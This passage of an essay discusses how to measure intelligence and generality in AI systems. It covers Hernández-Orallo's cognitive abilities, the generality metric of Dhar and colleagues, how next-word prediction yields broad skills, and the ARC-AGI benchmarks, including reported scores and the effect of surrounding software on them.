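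Hernández-Orallo lists 14 cognitive abilities, and he separates two abilities if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. A satnav can do much of "planning", which includes calculating the best course of action. It can do much less of "navigation", which on his list means moving safely between places when other objects and agents are in the way. A hiker might be better at navigation than at planning.

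Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. Changes invisible to humans can mislead image classifiers, which they compare to the way optical illusions fool people. One bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, nor do excellent results on one kind of task prove that it has broad abilities. For example, the network that learned Manhattan from shortest paths gave nearly perfect directions until it was forced to take a detour that wouldn't trouble a taxi driver.

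Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" from evaluation altogether. They propose to measure generality, which they define as the average performance of a model M over tasks t drawn from some distribution Q:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)]

In one illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimizes for all three sports and gets a versatile robot. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third searches for a hidden "athletic intelligence" that would explain success in every sport, but the sports make incompatible demands. The example is persuasive as a warning, though the first engineer succeeds partly because the tasks in Q already include the right sports. Someone has to choose Q, as with the weights in any other average.

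Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems with the same average can differ in an important way if one fails on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones, so they want to see how success changes with difficulty. This would be just as useful for a narrow system. A satnav company, for example, could report its results for quiet days separately from those for accidents and road closures.

They anticipate the objection that a system that works well in its domain doesn't need to be general, and reply that narrow systems are brittle and hard to maintain when conditions change. The evidence on travel times partly supports them, since irregular congestion caused about 60% of DiDi's major prediction failures. But DiDi reduced its errors by updating the same narrow system more often. And a phone keyboard has to react within 20 milliseconds, which limits how general it can be.

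### A narrow objective and a broad system

The training method alone does not determine whether a system is narrow or general. Gboard's network and a large language model both learn by raising the probability they assign to the next word, or piece of a word, in recorded text. Gboard's network became part of a keyboard, while the large language model became the basis of chatbots that can translate, write programs and answer questions about law.

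The difference comes partly from the text and partly from the size of the network. Someone who types "see you" gives the model little to learn beyond common phrases. But text also contains sums followed by their answers, English sentences followed by French translations, and descriptions of faulty programs followed by the corrected programs. A model that can do some of the sum will give the right answer a higher probability than one that only knows which digits are common. The training objective is a single number, but lowering it on such varied text can require many abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about prediction and steering also applies here, because text often records the results of somebody's planning.

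Next-word prediction doesn't account for all of this breadth. Dhar and colleagues describe how developers of several language models trained them further on many kinds of tasks, phrased as instructions, explicitly to improve their performance across tasks. The breadth is also uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of chatbots as "savant systems", which far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others.

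A system trained on a narrow objective may therefore develop broader abilities, but a low loss doesn't show that it has. Researchers have to test it on other tasks to find out. The Othello network, for example, had learned enough of the board to predict legal moves but couldn't reliably reconstruct the whole position.

### When the test of learning becomes a target

Chollet designed such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). Each of its 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to move one shape until it touches another. The tasks require only knowledge close to what Chollet thinks people are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept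 200 tasks private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them. According to Chollet, a typical person can solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, followed the original test with ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. These percentages measure skill and don't include the priors and experience in the denominator of Chollet's formula. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that AI systems have become vastly better at acquiring new skills, though they may well have.

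Keeping a test's puzzles secret stops developers from preparing for those particular puzzles, but once the test is famous, they can generate large numbers of similar ones and train on them. Chollet required that nobody be able to get a good result just by using unlimited training data. By that standard, a score of 92.5% is strong evidence of learning ability only if the developers also disclose how much relevant practice the model had.

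A high score may also be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Dhar and colleagues compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found only a limited relationship. Someone choosing a model for everyday questions therefore can't rely on its ARC score. The finding doesn't show that the puzzles measure the wrong thing, though, because popularity isn't intelligence either.

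In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces fixed puzzles with interactive environments. Humans can solve all of them, while the best AI model at the time scored about 0.5%. Less than six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation says it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

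The model was the same in both tests, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from the software around it. Barack and Jaegle would expect this, because they attribute performance to a system and its context together. To judge the 99.9% by Chollet's definition, we would also need to know how much of the skill OpenAI's engineers supplied when they designed those features.
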